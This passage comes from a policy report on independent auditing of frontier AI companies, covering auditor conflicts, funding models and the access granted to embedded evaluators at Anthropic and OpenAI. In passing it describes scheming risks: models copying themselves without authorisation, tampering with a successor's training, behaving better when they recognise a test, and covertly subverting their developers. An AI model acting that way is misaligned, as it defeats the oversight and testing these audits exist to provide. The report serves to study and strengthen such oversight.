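This figure measures how reliable the reviewers' average is, not the chance that all nine miss a fault. That chance depends on why their errors are related. If the reviewers share a component that cannot detect certain faults, adding more reviewers with the same component will not find them. In the example, such faults could make up as much as 11% of the total. If some faults are just harder to find than others, enough reviewers will find nearly all of them.

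Using models from different suppliers reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. The judges were rating text, so the figure for audits could be higher or lower.

### What the grades leave out

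A high grade for independence does not mean that the system is safe or that the auditor is competent. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade gives only "well-attested irrelevance". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* has a likely example. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and making the auditors more independent would not have widened it.

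Evidence can also be authentic but incomplete. One company that applied the scheme to its own records found 74 cases in which its software had stopped reading at a size limit of about eight megabytes. Nobody had tampered with these records, but they covered only part of the material. Ghanem and Al-Bander now want auditors to declare what each important record covers, separately from the grade. Their model has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would do very well.

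The largest omission for frontier AI companies is in the first column, which covers appointment and pay but not an examiner's friendships, career hopes or beliefs. It also leaves out any other business between the examiner's organisation and the company, which is the main difficulty with Accenture.

### Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation that Anthropic is paying for and will draw on Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge is a real qualification, because few nonprofit evaluators have watched thousands of office workers use these systems.

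Accenture gained some of that knowledge by selling Anthropic's products. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, including a practice dedicated to its Claude models and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore damage Accenture's sales. Accenture would no longer depend on Anthropic's evaluation fees if a pooled fund paid it instead, but it would still have this stake in the result.

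Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a larger stake in businesses continuing to buy frontier AI, whichever company supplies it.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture plainly fails this condition, yet it would get a 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same score as a laboratory that Anthropic hired only for this job.

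Accenture could keep Faculty's staff apart from the consultants who sell Claude and make sure that the Faculty staff's pay and promotion do not depend on those sales. This would help, but the same shareholders would own both businesses. Accenture's evaluators could still produce useful evidence that an auditor without such ties could weigh, but they are a poor choice to give the conclusion the public relies on.

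### Former employees and future ones

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. Evaluators who follow it must disclose relevant conflicts of interest and state whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) objects that the employment question leaves out recently ended jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

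In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of the company. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the talks. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because talks are not employment. In another example, someone who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers both cases, but a general duty is much easier to overlook than a specific question.

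Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest. A recusal rule requires people with a conflict to step aside from some or all of the work. A cooling-off rule requires people to wait a set period between working for a company and auditing it, or between auditing it and taking a job there.

Bak-Coleman points to medicine and science for models. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Requiring AI evaluators to disclose interests from the same period would burden them very little. A 48-month cooling-off rule would be severe, however, because in December 2026 it would reach back to about the launch of ChatGPT and stop almost anyone who had helped a company build its modern chatbots from auditing that company.

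The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a more useful compromise. Members of their guideline-writing panels who have a relevant tie, including one to a company with a competing product, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. In an AI audit, a former employee could explain how the company trains its models and where problems might be hidden, while colleagues without that history decided the audit's conclusions.

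Job talks between an evaluator and the auditee need a stricter rule, which is easy to write. The evaluator can either wait until the report is published before starting talks or leave the project first.

### Free computing and borrowed models

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. Some free use is unavoidable, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd to make the evaluator pay the company it is evaluating. Free credits for the evaluator's other research are more like a gift, which the company can stop giving. This matters less if the evaluator could afford the computing anyway.

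The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings. A company can formally comply and still be slow to renew an evaluator's credits or access after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access. A written allowance that the company could not cut until well after publication would reduce the pressure. Banning both fees and credits would only make evaluators dependent on donors instead. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in more established industries.

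Even an honest evaluator may miss the auditee's faults if it uses the auditee's model to do the audit. An attack that fools one model tends to fool others in the same family, and models tend to prefer text they would have written themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander give such an audit a 0, even if an outside firm carries it out. In their quantitative model, for most kinds of fault, an outside firm using the auditee's model family catches only about 9% of the faults the auditee missed. That figure assumes that 90% of the second model's misses have the same cause as the auditee's.

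An auditor that avoids using the auditee's model may give up the best tool available, and the closest substitute may belong to a competitor of the auditee. But many checks do not require a frontier model. A simple program can recount test results, and a person can reread the transcripts that matter. The auditor can reasonably use the auditee's model to suggest where to look, as long as the auditor confirms the model's findings by other means and does not take a lack of findings as evidence that nothing is wrong.

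### Do the evaluators think too much alike?

People can also share blind spots, even when they work separately. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

AI evaluators have much in common in their staff and funding. Bak-Coleman traced both for the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and found people moving between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at a university research centre with funding from the movement, and at one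 of the movement's grantmakers.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn of ideological capture as well as capture by industry. They argue that current plans for outside checks concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risk and neglect everyday harms from AI in areas such as hiring. They want lawmakers to decide which risks need independent checks. They work at organisations that might win business from a wider remit, but an evaluator who works only on biological weapons is unlikely to notice an unfair hiring tool.

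These two kinds of capture would bias an evaluator in different directions. Someone with friends at Anthropic may be too lenient with it, while someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be too ready to find danger. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Critics' beliefs could also bias an evaluation. Bak-Coleman calls the claim that AI is poised to destroy humanity a "crank" one, and an evaluator who shared that view might not look hard for catastrophic risks.

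The usual reply is that expertise is scarce. A handful of companies hold much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model, and people who worried early about catastrophic risk were among the first to study how to test for it. Excluding everyone with such a background could leave auditors who are independent but easy to fool. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the evaluator workforce is still at an early stage.

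This is a good reason to tolerate some ties for now, but it applies to only part of the work. Desai notes that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Statisticians, biologists and computer security specialists can also judge much of the evidence without having worked for an AI company. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members draw much of this criticism, itself wants companies to host several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and let them say publicly where they disagree.

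Nobody has measured how closely the evaluators' errors match. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents and checking which faults different AI auditors miss. The same test could be run with METR, Accenture and a university team, each working separately, to show whether hiring all three would catch many more of the faults than hiring one.

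## Who pays the auditor

In most markets for private audits, the company that needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. In credit rating it is called issuer-pays, because the bond's issuer pays for its rating. AI is moving toward the same model. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that organisations assessing AI generally relied on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies.

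Suppose an AI company pays an auditor $3 million a year, and both sides expect the work to last five years. If the first report is harsh, the company can hire someone else, and the auditor loses the remaining $12 million it expected. A lenient report costs the auditor nothing unless someone later exposes the mistake.

Having companies pay their own auditors can bias audits even if the auditors are honest. Auditors who depend on a client may start giving it the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Companies that can choose their auditor will also gradually move to more lenient ones. Stricter auditors then lose business, so the average audit becomes more lenient even if no individual auditor lowers its standards.

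Companies can also shop around for an auditor that will give them the result they want. Kalkar and colleagues recount how banks did this before the 2008 financial crisis. If one rating agency would not give a package of risky mortgages the top AAA rating, the bank went to another that would. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market.

### The Gujarat experiment

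The best evidence on payment comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a scheme under which heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sent the readings to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 (some $480) on average. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

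Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year trial, which changed four things:

- **Assignment:** the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
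- **Re-checks:** staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges take readings at plants in both groups to compare with the auditors' readings.

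Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. Under the trial arrangement, that share fell to about 5%. Some plants filed no report, and correcting for that makes the improvement about a fifth smaller. Several firms worked in both groups, and the same firm reported more pollution at trial plants than at ordinary ones, so the improvement did not come simply from the trial attracting more honest auditors.

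The trial plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The reduction was mainly in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from extreme readings at a few of the other plants, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what plants did only when the regulator was likely to act on them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For plants just over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

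Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015 (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). It also adopted a predetermined fee (3ie, 2019). India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But they do not address conflicts of interest arising from payment, and they leave fees to government guidelines (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025).

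### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes in their trial as a package, and they had too few plants to test each part separately. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore simplifies a little when it cites the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay for them.

Auditors at trial plants reported more pollution from the first season, a year before accuracy affected their pay, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at trial plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others. The re-checks also seem to have mattered, since an auditor's reports on ordinary plants became more accurate after the colleges had re-measured one of those plants. The evidence on the bonus and the re-checks is weaker than the main result, because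 the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus and they call the evidence on re-checks tentative.

Central payment probably did little by itself. Plants that could still pick their auditor would pick a lenient one, even if the fee came from a central pool. And if nobody re-measured, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing the readings. The Gujarat experiment therefore gives little support to a proposal for AI that adopts the central pool but leaves out the assignment of auditors and the re-checks.

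The pool also held money raised for the study rather than fees from the plants, so the trial tested a way of paying auditors but not a way of collecting the money from reluctant companies.

Frontier AI companies would be harder to audit in this way. In Gujarat, the colleges could sample the same chimney ten days later and compare their reading with the auditor's. A second AI team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but nobody can directly measure the true risk that the model will help someone build a weapon. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's second year, 34 audit firms, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and few organisations able to audit them. Random assignment might send computer security specialists to judge a claim about biology. An auditor may also need months to understand a frontier company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues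 suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

The auditors' behaviour is more likely to carry over to AI. The same audit firms filed more truthful reports when the plants they audited could not replace them and someone might check their work. AI evaluators may have stronger professional norms than Gujarat's auditors did, but relying on this would be rash.

### Credit ratings, car tests and Enron

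Credit rating resembles AI auditing more closely, because a few agencies make complicated judgements about events that may never happen. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of it. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

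Neither study was an experiment. The two agencies may have used different methods, but it isn't obvious why that difference would grow with the amount of business at stake. These studies suggest that commercial pressure can distort expert judgement even in a market with few sellers, where one might expect agencies to guard their reputations. They can't show how large the distortion would be in AI.

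Car emissions tests show how leniency can spread through a market. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that drivers are less likely to return to a testing station that failed their car, and that drivers who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Private stations with more chances to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. An AI auditor with three clients would have even more reason to be lenient because, unlike a station with thousands of customers, it can't afford to lose one.

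The best-known case of an auditor with too large a financial stake in keeping a client is Arthur Andersen, which sold the energy company Enron both audits and consulting. Raji and colleagues write that Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created a body, the PCAOB, to oversee auditors, but it still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Nor did it require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial markets regulator had testified in favour of this.

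Enron is one case, and the auditor's fees were only part of what went wrong. Most of the wider research also suggests that selling extra services to clients can compromise an auditor's work, but there are exceptions. Raji and colleagues mention a study in which such sales did not affect the quality of expert reports for takeover targets. Even so, Accenture's business selling Claude gives it the kind of stake that lawmakers tried to remove from accounting after Enron.

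### Other ways to pay

Each way of funding audits leaves somebody with power over the auditor's income.

| Model | Who provides the money | Who picks the auditor | Who can cut the money off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The audited company | The company | The company, when the contract ends |
| Pooled fund | All the audited companies, through fees to a separate body | The fund | Any company if fees are voluntary; lawmakers if they are compulsory |
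| Regulator-ordered review | The audited company | The regulator or the company | The regulator, by not ordering another review |
| Insurer pays | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer, or the company by changing insurer |
| Customers pay | Businesses that use the AI | The customers or their agent | The customers |
| Taxes | The public | A government body | Ministers or the legislature |
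| Endowed trust | One company, in advance | The trustees | The company, by not topping up the trust |

**Regulator-ordered review.** Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review, in which an independent expert examines a financial firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the regulator or the firm may appoint the expert. When the regulator appoints, the firm pays but has no control over the choice, which removes the expert's main incentive to be lenient. When the firm appoints, the expert has some incentive to be lenient, although the regulator still oversees the review. This model suits investigations after something has gone wrong better than routine audits, and it needs a regulator that can order a review, a power the British AI Security Institute lacks.

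An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it prefers an accurate auditor to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural funders of audits for this reason. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection system.

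But a boiler explosion does limited damage, and insurers can learn from many such explosions. An AI catastrophe could exceed any policy, and an insurer that will pay out at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurance is difficult because the risk is global, and they want stronger liability laws to support it. Insurers could sensibly pay for audits of ordinary harms, such as faulty medical advice, much sooner than for audits of catastrophic risk.

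**Customers.** Banks and hospitals that build on a frontier model could pay for an audit together. Investors pay for some credit ratings, so the people who rely on a judgement can sometimes fund it. But each customer would rather read the result for free while the others pay. Customers also can't force an AI company to open its files, and they would have little reason to pay for checks on dangers to strangers, such as an attack on a power grid.

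**Tax funding** frees the auditor from depending on the companies but exposes it to politics. A government may also choose to spend little, as with the American testing centre's $10 million budget. Kalkar and colleagues object that taxpayers would cover a cost that profitable companies create. Companies and governments can share the cost, as carmakers and the US government do for the Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research body.

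A company can fund outside oversight by endowing a trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members, and separate trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a member's contract.

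This protects individual members quite well. It protects the board less, because the board depends on Meta to refill the trust. As the money runs down, members might reasonably wonder whether their next decision will affect the top-up. A company could solve this with a large enough gift. The board's $130 million over six years comes to about $22 million a year, and a trust that spends 4% a year would need about $550 million to provide that indefinitely. The board would then no longer need the donor's money, but it would still need the donor's permission to see anything.

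### How a pooled fund could work

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that could begin without a law. AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Contributions would grow automatically with the industry, but a company that disliked its assessment could stop contributing.

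In their November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund instead. Their auditors are independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government or other authority has approved to check AI systems. They divide control of the money among several parties:

1. **Setting the fees.** A law would oblige companies to pay in advance. Fees would depend on how much work a company's systems are likely to need, on a sliding scale like the one clothing brands use to fund factory safety inspections. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget.
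2. **Approving auditors.** An oversight body would decide which IVOs are qualified, and for what kind of work. It would not carry out evaluations itself.
3. **Holding the money.** A fund administrator would collect the fees and pay the IVOs. It would sit inside the oversight body but have separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs would have a role.
4. **Assigning the work.** IVOs would bid by submitting a plan of the evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would check expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and compare prices only among bids that pass. Where several qualify, the fund could rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an IVO on the grounds of a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose another.
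5. **Paying.** The fund would pay at milestones, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final assessment. Payment would depend on whether certified evaluators did the work and followed their plan. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.

The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward auditors whose conclusions it liked. It would instead rely on the oversight body's quality reviews to learn which IVOs do good work.

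The fund would have separate budgets for audits, for shared methods and new auditors, for public reporting and for administration. The most important budget is a protected reserve, which would pay for repeat tests, responses to incidents and second opinions when a company disputes a finding. Neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto this work, which is the part of the design closest to Gujarat's re-checks. The oversight body would also review a random selection of finished audits.

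Gujarat assigned auditors by lot, whereas under this design a committee would choose among bids. This makes sense for such specialised work, but it gives companies a committee to lobby and auditors a reason to avoid upsetting it. Drawing lots among all the bids that pass the technical check would keep most of the benefits of both methods.

The other difference is that auditors in Gujarat earned more for being accurate, while Kalkar and colleagues would pay AI auditors for following a plan. An auditor could follow a poor plan faithfully and collect the full fee. A bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate because nobody knows the right answer to most AI audits. However, Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing disguised test cases into evaluators' routine work to check their competence, and the fund could partly reward accuracy by tying the fee to the results.

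A fund would not prevent every kind of leniency. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The fund could rotate auditors, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems, and research on mandatory rotation in accounting has had mixed results.

Companies could also lobby to keep the fees low for everyone. This is still better than the present arrangement, because companies would need a public campaign to underfund all auditors, whereas now a company can drop its auditor by not renewing the contract. The larger obstacle is that the fund requires legislation, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the administrator nor the oversight body exists yet.

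### What would it cost?

The size of the levy depends on a few numbers, and nobody has much experience to base them on. The following are assumptions for the sake of illustration:

- Five frontier AI companies each have two full audits a year, which makes 10 audits (N).
- Each audit takes 20 specialists six months, or 10 specialist-years (s).
- A specialist-year costs $800,000 (c), including computing, security and overheads. As a rough comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the British AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million and its technical staff at over 100, which comes to at most £660,000 each.
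- Re-checks add 20% to the cost (r), as if a second team repeated one audit in five.
- Administration, training and shared methods add another 30% (a).
- The five companies together spend $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure (B). This is an average of $60 billion, near the middle of the range that Koivula and Tlaie gave for top companies in 2025.

The levy, as a share of that spending, is:

N × s × c × (1 + r + a) / B

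The audits cost 10 × 10 × $800,000, or $80 million. Re-checks add $16 million and the other costs add $24 million, for a total of $120 million a year. A levy of 0.04% on $300 billion would cover this, slightly below the rate that Koivula and Tlaie propose. If the companies split the total equally, each would pay $24 million.

If every audit took five times as much work, the levy would still be only 0.2%. The choice of B matters because a company that rents its computing has little capital spending of its own and would pay almost nothing unless the levy counted the rent. But money is not the main difficulty, since Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture.

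Specialists are scarcer than money. The audits and re-checks in this example need 120 of them working full-time. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organizations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety, including government institutes, employed only a few hundred people in total. A generous levy introduced suddenly would mostly raise salaries, which is a good reason to spend some of the money on training.

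### The case for letting companies pay

A big advantage of having audited companies pay is that audits can start immediately. A company and an auditor can sign a contract this month, while a compulsory fund needs legislation, an administrator and a list of approved auditors. Speed matters because AI develops so fast that a mediocre audit now may be worth more than an excellent one in three years. Funding also grows with demand, without anyone planning it, because each new company that wants an audit pays for its own.

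Defenders can add that reputation limits the damage, because an auditor known for approving anything has little to sell to a company that wants to convince sceptics. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat. But reputation plainly was not enough there, and most plant owners wanted a report to keep the regulator away, not to convince anybody. Frontier AI companies may care more about being believed while audits are voluntary, but once a law requires an audit, some will want the cheapest one that satisfies it.

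The fairness argument is that those who create a risk should pay for checking it. Kalkar and colleagues agree, and cite the American drug industry, whose fees have helped fund the government's review of new medicines since 1992. They also draw on an economic argument that companies may spend too little on understanding the risks they create. These are good reasons to charge companies, but not to let them choose the auditor, and a compulsory fund would charge the same companies.

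Companies could also give up the choice of auditor sooner than any other part. Without waiting for a law, an AI company could pay a fixed fee in advance for several years, let an outside body pick the auditor from a published list, and set aside money for a second team to repeat a randomly chosen part of the work. This would reproduce much of the Gujarat package. The company could still abandon the arrangement, but only publicly, and the auditor would already have been paid.

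Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular funding model, because little evidence compares them, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Little has been put into practice so far. Even with a perfectly designed fund, auditors would depend on the companies for access unless the auditors also had a right to enter.

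## What auditors may see and what they may publish

An auditor can judge only what it sees, even if the company neither chose nor pays it. Its access can range from an ordinary chatbot account to a desk in the AI company's office and a staff login. Publication rights vary just as much, and an auditor that has read everything may be allowed to publish very little of it.

### Seven kinds of access

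The table lists kinds of access roughly from shallowest to deepest. The example is again a company's claim that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | An ordinary customer's account | Can a member of the public get dangerous instructions today? |
| Special test access | Unreleased versions, or versions without the usual filters | How much could the model help if its safeguards failed? |
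| Model internals | The trained parameters, and the activity inside the model as it answers | Does the model recognise the test, or know more than it shows? |
| Training records | Training data, copies saved at earlier stages, and records of what the training rewarded | Did the company train the model on pathogen research, or on the test questions? |
| Internal use | Logs of how staff and AI agents use the models, and alerts from monitoring | Do employees use a version without filters, and would anyone notice misuse? |
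| Staff interviews | Private conversations with the people who did the work | Did the biologists who ran the test think it was hard enough? |
| Governance records | Minutes, approvals and internal objections | Who accepted the remaining risk, and what had they read? |

The questions further down the table are more about the company than the model. An auditor with only the first two kinds of access could report that the model refused every dangerous request, but not whether the company would have released the model if it had complied.

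Auditors don't have to get these kinds of access in order, and the deepest access is not always the most useful. Researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside a model, so an auditor may learn more from an hour with the person who designed the biology test than from a copy of the model's parameters.

The table covers only what the developer holds. Kalkar and colleagues also want auditors to see what happens at the businesses that use a model, including operating logs, complaints, incident records and interviews with staff. If a hospital's software gives bad advice because nurses have learned to click past its warnings, an auditor could not discover this at the AI company. Hospitals, in turn, rarely hold the developer's information, so Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share it with whoever audits the hospital's system.

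### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, sets out three problems with this timing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

The first problem is timing, because companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a model with bad aims could do harm there. Apollo's examples are a model that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and one that tampers with the training of its successor. Apollo also cites a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. It arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

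Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. If the company's monitoring misses some of the places where staff run a model, a tester who sees only the model won't discover the gap.

The third problem is evaluation awareness, where a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

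Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to work as an embedded evaluator when it published the piece. The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A novice who wants help with a weapon will mostly use the released model, so good tests of that model can measure much of that risk. A test just before release comes too late for a model that might undermine its developer, because the model can do so from the day staff start using it.

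### The September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and proposed that every frontier company do the same. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would have "ongoing" and "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

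Neither pledge specified what an evaluator could publish or what "employee-like" meant, which was unclear because a new recruit and a head of safety can open very different files. Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions. The Forum asked for access to the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. It also asked for candid one-to-one conversations with employees.

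Under the letter, evaluators would have full editorial control and could publish their findings and evidence. The company could ask for redactions only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could also go straight to the company's board, which matters if managers want to keep a bad result from the directors. Evaluators would have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

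Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would make embedded evaluation much more like an audit than general access alone would.

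### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It gave the six team members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This is close to what the open letter had asked for. Anthropic also cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese report's headline.

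By then, METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

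### The OpenAI agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

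| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six with access; about 2.5 full-time equivalents on the research-speed study | Six |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the study | Four months |
| Open to them | Internal tools, a private risk report, internal data, staff | Selected models and saved copies, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, staff |
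| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Use of interviews | No separate published rule | Only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator may say about gaps | That the company redacted material, and whether findings depended on it significantly | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions, and what it could not assess |

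If all six Apollo staff work full-time, they will put in nearly four times as much labour as METR did on its study. They also have a better-defined job, which is to assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not encourage its models to covertly subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

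An outsider with only the finished model could investigate the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs of how OpenAI uses its models. The arrangement is closer to an audit than most outside testing has been, because Apollo is to publish reasoned conclusions about stated claims.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrower. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the company rewards success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run and within limits agreed in advance. It could therefore find serious problems there without being able to say whether other runs have them. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but OpenAI has given it free use of models.

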